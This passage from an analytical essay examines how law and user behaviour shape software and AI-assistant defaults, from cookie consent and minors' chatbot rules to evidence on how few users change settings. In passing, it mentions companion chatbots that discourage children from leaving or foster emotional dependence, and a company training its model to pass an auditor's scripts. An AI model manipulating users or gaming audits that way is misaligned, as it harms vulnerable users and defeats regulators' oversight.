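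The *Planet49* judgment of 2019 concerned an online lottery run by the company Planet49, whose entry form had two checkboxes. People had to tick the first, which allowed advertisers to contact them, to enter. The second, which allowed the company to track their browsing with cookies, was already ticked, but they could untick it and still enter. As the law firm HSF Kramer (2019) explains, the EU's Court of Justice held that the second box could not establish consent, because consent requires active behaviour and a person who leaves a tick in place may never have read the text beside it.

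The court did not ban tracking or preselected settings in general. A company that relies on consent must make "no" the default, but the GDPR allows companies to process data on other legal grounds, which matters for those that train AI models on users' chats.

The UK's children's code, which its data protection regulator has applied since 2021, is closer to what supporters of protective defaults want. Online services that children are likely to use must give them high-privacy settings by default, unless the company can show a compelling reason not to, taking account of the child's best interests. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but the regulator and the courts take the code into account when they apply data protection law. The UK's version of Article 25 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) now also refers to children's different needs at different ages and stages of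 development.

### American laws on minors' feeds

In 2024 New York and California passed laws on what they call addictive feeds, which select posts based on what a service has learned about the user. Both laws prohibit companies from showing such feeds to minors without a parent's consent, so a minor gets a plainer feed by default and only the parent can change it. California's law also set other defaults, such as private accounts and hidden "like" counts.

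NetChoice, a trade association of large technology companies, sued California on free-speech grounds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of the law but blocked the default on like counts. It treated that provision as a restriction on the content of speech, which American courts rarely allow. A law on how readily a chatbot should disagree with people would probably face the same objection, because it would regulate what the chatbot says. A law on whether the chatbot stores its replies might be easier to defend.

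California has since gone further. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills in September that also limit chatbot sessions. A time limit that nobody can lift is a ban on longer sessions, even if it was first proposed as a gentler setting.

### Companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, became law in October 2025. It applies to companies that run companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, and most of it concerns disclosure and safety. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, companies must warn that the chatbots may not suit minors, keep procedures to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and direct users to crisis helplines.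 Companies must start reporting annually to the state in July 2027.

The California Legislature makes only one of companies' duties towards minors a default. Companies must remind users they know to be minors, "by default" and at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The duties to tell minors that they are talking to an AI and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images do not have this qualification.

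An earlier draft, which went to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, went further. It would have required reminders for all users, including adults, at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that. It would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The legislature dropped this second duty, so the final law requires reminders during long conversations but does not regulate the practices that prolong them.

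Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none has become law. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require parental settings, child safety by design and independent audits. According to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*, the CHATBOT Act would require children under 13 to use a family account. A House bill, reported by Whitford (2026) for the news service MLex, would require developers to disable harmful design features for minors and regularly assess whether their products foster emotional dependence.

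*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, examines how well existing law deals with companion apps. Researchers tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. They concluded that the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative practices but is hard to apply to such apps, partly because it requires "significant harm", which often excludes psychological harm.

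The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026 to fill that gap. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that the Act's Article 14 covers both companion and general chatbots that minors can access. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it. Social networks, video services and games could not activate a built-in companion automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, adds that minors' profiles would be private by default, with location, camera and microphone off.

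Article 14 would also require providers to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This is closer to a ban than a default, because a child could turn on a microphone setting but could not make such behaviour lawful by changing a setting.

All these rules depend on knowing who is a minor. In *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, LaCasse quotes both BEUC's director and a technology lobby group on the privacy risks of checking ages, and notes that Australian teenagers have found easy ways around their country's social media ban. Protecting everyone by default would avoid age checks, but it would impose the same defaults on adults who may not want them.

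### An off switch for adults

The Commission had to make that choice in its proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026. The proposal would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and apply to businesses online and offline. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. If they adopt the proposal, its rules would apply twelve months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

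Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. Companies would have to let adults switch them off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports that the Commission considered requiring companies to turn them off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it worried about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights and finds this unconvincing, since people can enjoy a service without wanting its owner to keep testing ways to hold their attention.

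She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out respondents who did not support action. The figure is perhaps surprisingly low for a group that already supported action.

The Commission's best argument for an off switch is that people differ in which features they want. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the switch by pointing to adults who like streaks in exercise and language-learning apps. Virkkunen promised that the switch would be "very visible". Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, replied that making users turn the features off themselves was not enough. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate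 the law for the Greens, predicted another "stupid cookie banner".

If the earlier findings on inattention apply here, an off switch will help people who already know they have a problem but do little for those who have not noticed one. Turning everything off by default has drawbacks too, but a language learner who wants streaks can see that they are missing and turn them back on. This favours the stricter default for features whose absence people notice. The argument is weaker for subtler features, such as an assistant's habit of ending each reply with a question.

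The rules differ a good deal in how much they rely on defaults:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Default | Ban or other duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 25(2) | In force | Only the data necessary for each purpose | None in this clause |
| *Planet49* | EU case law | An empty box where a company relies on consent | Companies can't treat an untouched tick as consent |
| UK children's code | In force | High privacy for children | Companies must justify any other default |
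| California's 2024 feed law | Most of it survived an appeal in 2025 | Private accounts; the court blocked hidden like counts | No addictive feeds without a parent's consent |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Break reminders for known minors | Disclosure, crisis procedures, measures against sexual material |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | No reuse of minors' earlier chats; private profiles | No features likely to create emotional dependency |
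| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | In-game currencies off for minors | No manipulative design; an off switch for adults |

None of them specifies how readily an assistant should object when an adult wants to quit a job. The Digital Fairness Act might cover flattery that manipulates people into, for example, keeping a subscription, but whether an assistant objects when the person with no savings wants to quit would still depend mostly on the developer's judgement.

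### Defaults that firms undo

A legal default protects people only while they keep it. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, argues that policymakers generalised too far from automatic pension enrolment. An employer that enrols its staff has little reason to talk them out of the plan, but a company that loses money from a protective default has a strong reason to talk its customers out of it and usually knows how to reach them.

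Willis's main example is the American rule on bank overdrafts. When a customer tries to spend more than the account holds, the bank can decline the payment or cover it and charge a fee. Since 2010, a Federal Reserve rule has prohibited banks from charging this fee on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer has opted in. By default, the bank either declines the transaction or covers it for free.

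Pension defaults hold partly because leaving them takes effort. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), a Credit Slips blog post about the article, Willis writes that banks made the overdraft default harder to keep than to leave. She argues that firms can also design the process so that the people who leave the default are the ones most harmed by leaving. The default then appears to protect consumers while helping firms resist demands for stricter rules.

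For this reason, a regulator who looks only at how many customers keep a protective default can overestimate the rule's success. Suppose a bank has 100 customers, ten of whom overdraw ten times a year while the rest overdraw once. If only those ten opt in, 90 percent of customers keep the default, but the bank still collects 100 of the 190 possible fees.

Willis gives four conditions under which a policy default will not stick:

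- firms have a motive to oppose it
- those firms have access to the consumer
- consumers find the decision confusing
- consumers' preferences are uncertain.

AI companies meet the second condition unusually well. A bank has to send a letter or train its staff to raise the subject, but an assistant is already talking with the customer, sometimes every day. If the law required memory to be off by default, the assistant could advise a user about quitting a job and then offer to remember their finances for next time. The offer might be helpful, and users may not recognize it as a sales pitch.

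The other conditions depend on the setting. Many people probably find data settings confusing, and few have firm views about memory before they have used it. A company might gain a lot if memory keeps customers from leaving, but it gains little from long bullet points. A legal default on bullet points would therefore hold quite well, but there is no need for one. Companies have the most reason to undo the same defaults that legislators have the most reason to set.

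### Limits on asking, and rules on results

One response is to restrict how firms may ask people to change a default. Suppose leaving a default costs someone *c* in effort, refusing a request to leave it costs *r*, and the person values the default at *d* more than the alternative. Someone who expects *k* more requests will give in when

*kr* > *c* + *d*.

With *r* at 0.5, *c* at 1 and *d* at 3, a person who expects ten requests gives in, because refusing them all is a burden of 5 and giving in is a burden of 4. If the law allows only one request, the burden of refusing falls to 0.5 and the person keeps the default. The calculation leaves out persuasion, but it explains how a company can get agreement from people who don't want what it is offering.

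The Digital Fairness Act would restrict requests by blacklisting repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, also lists pre-ticked extras. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points to Article 29, which would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. This broad prohibition is a sensible answer to the overdraft problem because it doesn't require legislators to predict every trick.

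It is less clear how these limits would apply to an assistant. Repeated pop-ups are easy to count. But if an assistant says in ten conversations that it could have given better advice with memory on, it may be nagging, or it may be accurately explaining its limitations. A regulator could allow the explanation only when a user asks for something that needs memory. The company would then have to train the model to follow that rule, and someone would have to check whether the model did.

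Another way to protect a default is to give someone else control of it. Under the Digital Fairness Act, minors would need a parent's approval to activate in-game currencies. A game company would then have to persuade the parent, who is probably less tempted to buy than the child. This rule would be hard to justify for adults, and few would accept a law that made them ask a relative before turning on an AI system's memory.

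Willis concludes that a default is unlikely to protect people from determined firms without substantive regulation, meaning rules on the product itself. A cap on overdraft fees, for example, would protect customers whether or not they had opted in. In a 2015 article she also proposed that firms should have to demonstrate results, such as by having independent testers check whether customers understand what a product costs them.

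Rules that regulate results leave a company free to choose its own design, so they don't become obsolete when the design changes. They also address Domínguez de Olazábal's worry that companies could use an off switch as a defence for manipulation. A company that had to show that people do not use its app compulsively could not meet that requirement just by offering an off switch. But somebody has to define and measure compulsive use. A ban is simpler, though it takes the feature away from people who benefit from it. For loot boxes, which are game purchases with random contents, the Digital Fairness Act would ban sales to under-18s and let everyone else disable them.

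### Inspecting a switch and testing a tendency

An inspector can check a data setting by opening a new account and seeing whether the switch is on or off. The company's records should show whether the switch works as described. But even data settings can be complicated to check. The KIDS Act would let a chatbot reuse a minor's earlier conversations for safety because, as Roeingh points out, a system with no record of last night's disclosure of suicidal thoughts could miss vital context. An inspector could confirm that memory was off and still have to work out whether the company was using the safety exception too freely.

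If a companion chatbot has been trained in a way that tends to keep children talking, no setting records this tendency and it shows up in only some replies, so an auditor has to test a sample. Suppose a law allowed no more than 2 percent of a chatbot's replies to a child's goodbye to discourage the child from leaving. An auditor scripts 1,000 goodbyes and finds 26 such replies, or 2.6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 3.6 percent, so the chatbot may well be within the limit. With the same rate in 10,000 conversations, the interval would be 2.3 to 2.9 percent, and the auditor could be fairly sure that the company had broken the law. If the chatbot does something only once in a thousand conversations, the auditor needs to test about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at all.

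Software can run that many conversations cheaply, but they may not resemble real ones. A user's chat history can make a model more agreeable, and an auditor who used only fresh accounts would miss that change. A company could also train its model to do well on the auditor's scripts, or release a new version a week after passing the audit.

Emotional dependence is harder still to regulate because it can develop even if no reply breaks a rule. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and promises always to be there. Each message might seem kind on its own. The same companion could affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and its warmth may come from training, which Article 14 does not expressly address.

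The most direct test would be to randomly assign children to a warmer or a cooler version of the chatbot and follow them for months, but few parents would volunteer a child for the version researchers suspected was harmful. A law could instead prohibit specific behaviours that seem to lead to dependence, such as acting hurt when a child leaves. Auditors could test for these behaviours, although a chatbot that avoided all of them might still make some children dependent.

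The KIDS Act would put much of this burden on companies. LaCasse reports that very large platforms would have to demonstrate that their services are safe by design, submit compliance plans to the Commission, and have an independent auditor examine new products. The Commission would have to finish investigations of suspected violations within 90 days, a short time to study a harm that may take months to appear. Shifting the burden of proof also doesn't define what result would count as safe. Without an agreed test, a cautious company might make its chatbot cold to every teenager, while a less cautious one might commission a lenient audit.

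Fines also have to be larger when defaults are harder to test. In the two-style example, the company gains 0.90 per user from shipping the harmful default, so a fine deters it only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 0.90. A fine of just over 1 per user is enough if inspectors catch nine in ten illegal switches, but it has to be more than 9 if they catch one in ten illegal tendencies.

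## How many people change their settings

Whether defaults become norms depends on how many people change them, and about half of Roshan's employees changed theirs. The usual evidence that few people change software defaults is a statistic designers have repeated for years, that fewer than 5 percent of users change any of their settings.

### The 5 percent figure

*Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011), a blog post, describes an experiment from the early days of personal computers. Jared Spool, a usability researcher, and his colleagues asked people to email them the file in which Microsoft Word kept its settings, and several hundred did. The researchers then wrote a program to count how many of the 150 or more settings each person had changed, and found that more than 95 percent of people had changed none.

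One of those settings was autosave, which protects a document if the computer crashes. It was off by default in that version of Word, so nearly everyone was working without it. Participants told the researchers that Microsoft must have had a reason for turning it off. Spool asked friends at Microsoft, who found out that a programmer had filled the settings file with zeroes as a placeholder, expecting someone to tell him the real defaults later. Nobody did, and autosave stayed off because zero meant "off".

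The story is better evidence of how people think about defaults than of how many change them. Spool gives no date or exact sample size, and doesn't explain how he found his participants. He reports that programmers and designers almost always changed their settings, often more than 40 percent of them. If so, these two groups can't have made up much more than 5 percent of the sample, which is surprisingly few among people willing to look for a configuration file on a hard disk. Spool adds that later versions of the experiment consistently gave the same result, but he includes no figures from them.

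The statistic has broadened as people have repeated it. Pixel Envy's *Why Default Settings Should Be Right* quotes a Guardian article that credits the experiment to Microsoft researchers who wanted to turn people's preferences into the new defaults. Rohith, in *The UX of default settings in a product*, cites Spool for the general claim that less than 5 percent of users change default settings, but Spool had counted people who changed any setting in one version of one word processor.

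### WordPerfect and Office

A better-documented study of a rival word processor found almost the opposite. In *User Customization of a Word Processor*, Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996) recruited 101 registered users of WordPerfect 6.0a for Windows without telling them that the study was about customization. After 28 days, the researchers used a disk they had mailed out to copy each person's configuration files, then compared these with the original settings. Ninety-two percent of participants had customized something, and the average participant had made about nine changes.

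Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. Page and colleagues counted the use of macros, which are recorded sequences of commands, even when the macro came with the program. But 86 percent of participants had also changed their general preferences, the kind of change Spool was looking for. WordPerfect backed up documents every ten minutes by default. Thirty-seven percent of participants had changed that interval, and about three quarters of those, or more than a quarter of all participants, had shortened it. Hardly any of Spool's Word users had turned on this kind of protection against crashes.

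The WordPerfect sample probably overrepresented keen users, since its members had registered their software and were willing to run a stranger's disk and mail it back. People who used the program more also customized it more. Page worked for Novell, which then owned WordPerfect and had some reason to welcome a finding that customers use its features. Still, the study compared actual files from a known group, so it deserves more weight than Spool's account.

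The more settings a program has, the more likely users are to change at least one. If a program has 150 settings and 1 percent of users change each one, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 percent, will change at least one. Nearly all users may therefore change something even if few change any particular setting. Although 92 percent of the WordPerfect users customized something, only 25 percent set the ruler to show permanently, 15 percent changed the zoom and 4 percent edited the menus.

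Microsoft's *Let's Talk About Customization* describes a later and much larger set of data, collected from about a hundred million people who used Office 2003. Fewer than 2 percent of sessions had customized toolbars or menus, and in 85 percent of those the user had customized no more than four commands. By comparison, 77 percent of the WordPerfect users had customized their button bar. The button bar was easy to edit, which may explain some of the difference, but the difference is probably due more to the sample, which was limited to 101 registered users.

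Willison (2006), a programmer's blog, summarized the Office result as 98 percent of people never having customized their toolbars. Microsoft had counted sessions, so the share of people could be higher or lower. Customizers would make up about 0.4 percent of users if they opened Office five times as often as everyone else, and nearly 4 percent if they opened it half as often. The WordPerfect study suggests that customizers are heavier users, so the summary may understate how many people kept the default. The word "never" is also a problem, because a session with standard toolbars could belong to someone who had customized them and changed them back, or who was using a second computer.

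### When the product asks

Rates can be much higher when people don't have to look for the setting. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and a great many people have refused. Their refusals are good evidence that they dislike being tracked, but not that they explore their settings, because the question appears on screen and they can refuse with one tap. Browser choice screens likewise helped Firefox most on the phones where most people saw them.

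The measured refusal rate depends on who is counted. iPhone owners can turn off all tracking requests at once, after which apps can't ask them. Including these people with those who refuse individual apps gives a higher rate than counting only people who answered a request.

At least one AI company has reported a high rate of users changing a setting. Health is a part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness data. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), more than 70 percent of Health users had chosen to let ChatGPT use this data without asking them each time. This rate may not be typical of other settings, because users who didn't make the change had to keep answering requests. Everyone in the group had also already trusted ChatGPT with health data, so they were probably less worried about privacy than the average user.

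In September 2026, OpenAI cited the figure as its reason for changing the default. New Health connections now follow the user's general setting for plugins, which allows low-risk uses of data without a permission request unless the user changes it. If OpenAI publishes the same statistic next year, it will probably be higher, but it will be less informative because it will combine people who chose this setting with people who did nothing.

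An earlier change could have given researchers a good comparison. In June 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to free users' recent conversations as well as to its saved memories. Free users in most of Europe saw a prompt asking whether to enable this, while those elsewhere who already had memory on got it automatically. OpenAI's announcement did not include the share of each group that ended up with the feature. A large gap would have been informative, even though Europeans may feel differently about privacy than other users.

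### One in five on a paid panel

For AI assistants, the closest thing to a measured rate of lasting customization comes from recruitment for a study of a different question. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) examined why and how people customize "social AI", meaning systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.ai that can assist people and also simulate a social presence. To find people who had customized these systems, the researchers recruited members of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, who were in the United States or Britain and reported experience with social AI.

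Between November 2025 and April 2026, 1,071 people answered a screening question about whether they had "personalized an AI companion in a more permanent way (beyond one-off prompts)". The examples given were custom instructions and building one's own chatbot. Of the respondents, 213 (20 percent) said yes, and the other 858 said no, maybe or not sure.

Of the 213, Skjuve and colleagues excluded 16 who seemed to have misunderstood what customization was, which reduces the rate to 18 percent. They excluded another 28 who appeared to have used AI to write their answers. These 28 may well have customized a chatbot, but if none had, the rate would be 16 percent.

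The true rate among ordinary users is probably lower still. People who answer surveys for money spend a lot of time online and are likely to be comfortable with software. The sample also included only people with a perfect approval record on Prolific. Participants got £2.25 for a survey of about 18 minutes if they passed the screening and 10 pence if they failed, so anyone who guessed what the researchers wanted had a reason to say yes.

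The wording may also have caused some undercounting. Someone who has told ChatGPT to keep its answers short might not think of it as an "AI companion" and so answer no. Some people who answered "maybe" or "not sure" had presumably changed something too. These errors could offset part of the exaggeration, but there is no way to tell how much. The question also covered any change people had ever made, so someone who had since deleted the instructions or stopped using the product could still answer yes.

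Of the final 169 people who had customized an assistant, 83 percent wanted it to be more useful, with clearer answers or less repetition, for example, while 40 percent wanted emotional support or companionship. Only 19 percent wanted more pushback. They numbered about 32, or 3 percent of everyone who answered the screening question. Skjuve and colleagues warn against reading much into the percentages, since they come from sorting written answers into themes. Even so, very few people seem to make lasting changes to an assistant's default readiness to disagree.

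About 70 percent of the final group had revised their first attempt. This is consistent with the WildChat conversations, where people who customized early tended to keep customizing. The average number of changes per user could therefore rise considerably without many more people making changes.

### When ChatGPT chose the model

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, which makes it slower but usually better at hard questions. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted one generally had to select it. On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router, software that sent each message to either a fast model or a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*, the router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

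Three days later, Willison (2025) quoted figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the share of users who used reasoning models each day:

| Plan | Before the router | With the router |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus | 7% | 24% |

This was close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter would. The users were largely the same from one week to the next, but most of them no longer had to choose a reasoning model in order to use one. Even on Plus, a paid plan that included several reasoning models, 93 percent of users used none on a typical day before the change.

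A controlled experiment would have kept some users on the old menu. GPT-5 was also a new and heavily publicized model, and people may have tried harder questions on it out of curiosity. Altman's figures covered only the first few days, so some of the increase could have faded. But curiosity alone is unlikely to have multiplied free users' daily use by seven, and the router is the more likely explanation for most of the change.

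The router selected reasoning for the new users, so the figures don't show that all of them wanted it or benefited from it. Some would probably have preferred a faster answer. The 93 percent of Plus users who had used no reasoning model on a given day were not all making a mistake either, since simple tasks such as converting ounces to grams don't need several minutes of computation. Even with the router, about three quarters of Plus users used no reasoning model in a day.

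A daily share can also be much lower than the share of people who ever use a feature. If the same 7 percent of Plus users selected a reasoning model every day, only 7 percent would use one over a month. If every Plus user instead had an independent 7 percent chance of selecting one each day, about 89 percent (1 − 0.93³⁰) would use one at least once in 30 days. With a daily chance of 1 percent, the monthly share would be 26 percent. Many people may therefore have known the old menu but seldom used it, and Altman's figures don't separate them from people who had never opened it.

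OpenAI later withdrew automatic selection in stages. Within a week of the launch, it added a menu with the options "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and advised that most users would want "Auto". On 11 December 2025 it removed automatic switching to reasoning for people on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription than Plus. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI's stated reason was "To maximize choice".

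Cost and speed may have mattered more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* pointed out that the new default was the fastest and cheapest model in its series. It suggested that most users don't like to wait, and argued that OpenAI should have taught them when waiting is worthwhile. Free users who valued accuracy had the same access to reasoning as before the change, but now had to ask for it.

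Subscribers kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a "Configure" menu, though it stayed on for people whose last chat had used it. In August, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), Plus and Pro users got a slider to set how much thought goes into an answer, and free users got a "Think" button. On 14 September OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro as well, except when ChatGPT switches for safety reasons.

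Users of all these plans now choose reasoning by hand again, much as they did before GPT-5. If the share of free users who use reasoning each day fell back towards 1 percent, that would confirm that the router had caused the rise, but OpenAI's announcements of the withdrawal don't include new daily figures. The comparison would also be less reliable than it would have been in 2025, because a visible "Think" button is easier to find than an entry in a model menu, and OpenAI's fast models have begun to do a little reasoning on harder questions.

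### What companies do not report

Public figures on how many people use custom instructions, personality menus and memory switches are hard to find. These settings matter most for the claim that an assistant's defaults become norms. OpenAI has offered a choice of personalities since August 2025, but its announcements of these and of the later controls for tone and layout don't include usage figures.

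In March 2026 OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality, partly to simplify the menu, and moved everyone who had selected it to the default. It again didn't say how many people that was. Such a change raises the share of people on the default even though none of them chose to switch, so a low rate of customization can partly reflect the removal of options.

OpenAI can clearly measure such rates, but it tends to release them alongside decisions they support. Altman's figures made the router look like a success, the Health figure justified a looser default, and when the company announced GPT-4o's retirement, it mentioned that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. These figures may all be correct, but outsiders don't know what the unreleased ones look like, a problem similar to publication bias in research on nudges.

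Neither Anthropic's figures on requests about tone and format nor counts of saved memories show how many people change their settings. A person with good custom instructions may never need to make such requests, and the memory counts leave out anyone who turned memory off.

### Grading the rates

Two accurate surveys of the same product could give very different rates, partly because a company may offer a setting to only some of its users. About one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays, so if 12 percent of subscribers used a subscriber-only feature, they would make up about 1 percent of all weekly users. The 12 percent figure is the better measure of whether people like the feature, but the 1 percent figure is better for estimating how many people have the default.

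The table grades each rate by whether the researchers or company observed what people did, whether it is clear whom they counted, and how well the rate measures how many users keep a default.

| Rate | What it counts | Period | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% changed any Word setting (Spool) | People who emailed in a file | When they sent it | Poor: real files, but no date, sample size or recruitment method |
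| 92% customized WordPerfect (Page and colleagues) | Registered users | After 28 days of recording | Fair: careful measurement, but a small and probably keen sample |
| Under 2% with customized toolbars or menus (Microsoft) | Office 2003 sessions | During each session | Good for toolbars and menus, poor for other settings |
| Over 70% allowed use of health data (OpenAI) | People using ChatGPT's Health feature | By September 2026 | Poor: a select group choosing between permission and repeated requests |
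| 20% had lastingly personalized an AI (Skjuve and colleagues) | Paid panel members with experience of social AI | Ever | Fair: a clear question, but self-reported and probably too high |
| Use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and from 7% to 24% (Altman) | Free and Plus users of ChatGPT | Each day | Good for the effect of automatic selection, poor for how many people ever chose a model |

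None of the AI rates is a good measure of how many people have changed an assistant's manner, but the Skjuve figure is the most relevant. If 20 percent of users have made a lasting customization, the chance that two randomly chosen users have both made none is 64 percent. With the stricter count of 16 percent, it is 71 percent. About 3 percent of the panel had tried to make a lasting change to the assistant's readiness to disagree, so the chance that neither of two users has tried this is 94 percent. That chance would be lower on days when people remember to ask for objections in the chat itself.

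## Whether AI defaults hold harder than software settings

The defaults of an AI assistant could be harder to leave than those of a word processor. Most of an assistant's behaviours appear in no menu, and users don't see the answer that another setting would have produced. They may also take a fluent answer as advice and act on it. Once a Word user turned autosave on, it stayed on and worked the same way every day, whereas a standing instruction to an assistant may lose its effect as a chat goes on. However, users can easily ask an assistant for something else.

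### Defaults that appear in no menu

A language model asked to name a tree will almost certainly answer "oak", a default that no settings page lists. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, put 31 requests of this kind to 44 models, four times each. Oak made up 94 percent of the trees named. But some models had stable answers that differed from the usual ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, kept naming gouda when asked for a cheese, while most models named cheddar. Parikh counted 144 such answers across the models.

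Parikh then repeated those requests 20 times in ordinary chat and 20 times asking for the answer in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Asking for JSON significantly changed 76 of the 144 answers (53 percent), though roughly one in ten of these changes may be a false alarm. Often the model switched to the answer that most models give. JSON also produced new defaults. Fable, for example, never named carpenter as an occupation in chat but did so 90 percent of the time in JSON. A careers website whose software collects answers in JSON could therefore suggest different jobs from the ones its designers saw when testing the model in chat, even though no one chose the change.

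In *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh widened the test to 105 models and 96 requests, and compared the answers with a survey of American undergraduates from around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that both covered. Oak made up 95 percent of the models' trees but 31 percent of people's. Switching assistants would seldom help a user escape such a default, and asking for originality doesn't help much either. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78 percent of the answers.

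The census shows that models have many defaults that nobody lists, but not that those defaults are hard to change once a user notices them. A user who doesn't want durian, for example, can ask for another fruit. One-word answers also can't measure tone or readiness to disagree.

Listing every preference in advance isn't practical. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules at once. By 80 rules, the share of essays that followed every rule had reached its lowest level, whatever the list's format. Requiring full compliance is a strict standard, because a model that followed each rule 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in only 9 percent of essays. But a free ChatGPT user would reach the length limit first, because 1,500 characters of custom instructions leave fewer than 19 for each of 80 rules.

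### The answer the user never sees

A Google user can open Bing in another tab and compare the results. If a user wonders whether an assistant was too encouraging, they can ask it to try again, but the second answer usually comes from the same default as the first.

People can also miss a slant in the answer they do see. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), students wrote about women and men with help from a gender-biased AI assistant, a neutral one, or no AI. Those with the biased assistant portrayed women as having markedly less agency, but their portrayals of men stayed the same. None of the 83 students who used an assistant reported any unusual suggestions. Students with the neutral assistant wrote less stereotypically than those without AI, so a default that people don't notice can also do some good.

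Users may also not come up with an alternative of their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examined an assistant that puts suggestions at the cursor, as many email programs do. Writers shifted from retrieving ideas from memory to judging and elaborating on the AI's suggestions.

Telling people how a default affects them may not be enough to make them leave it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* found that readers judged people who wrote with AI to be more opinionated, more competent and more positive. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them. When the researchers trained models to reduce the distortions, writers accepted the help less often. However, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on a writing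 assistant when the researchers presented it as having particular values.

### Answers that read as advice

In the meta-analysis of default studies, defaults had larger effects when they looked more like recommendations. An assistant's answer about quitting a job is often a recommendation, which a default ringtone barely resembles.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely people follow AI recommendations. In the study, 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI portfolios generated from the same product information, an aggressive one from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o, and could revise their choice. If everyone had copied the AI, the two groups' final portfolios would have differed as much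 as the recommendations did. The actual difference was 37 percent of that. Eighty-one percent of participants revised their choice, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway.

The participants therefore took on more or less risk depending on which of one company's models had advised them. Eloquence doesn't seem to have been the cause, because showing half the participants a short rationale with the numbers made no detectable difference. *Tailored to you* (2026) does, however, cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Perhaps people are already inclined to follow a recommendation, so a decent reason adds little but a poor one puts them off.

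Choi and colleagues' participants had to commit to a portfolio before they saw the advice, which probably gave them an initial answer to stick with. Many people who consult a chatbot don't have an answer yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which access to AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even though the advice was usually wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy.

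These experiments show that people act on an AI's recommendations, and so carry its defaults into their own decisions, but not that people treat an assistant's manner as a recommendation for how they should be advised. The closest evidence for the second claim is still that Word users assumed Microsoft must have had a reason for leaving autosave off.

### A cold assistant that warms up

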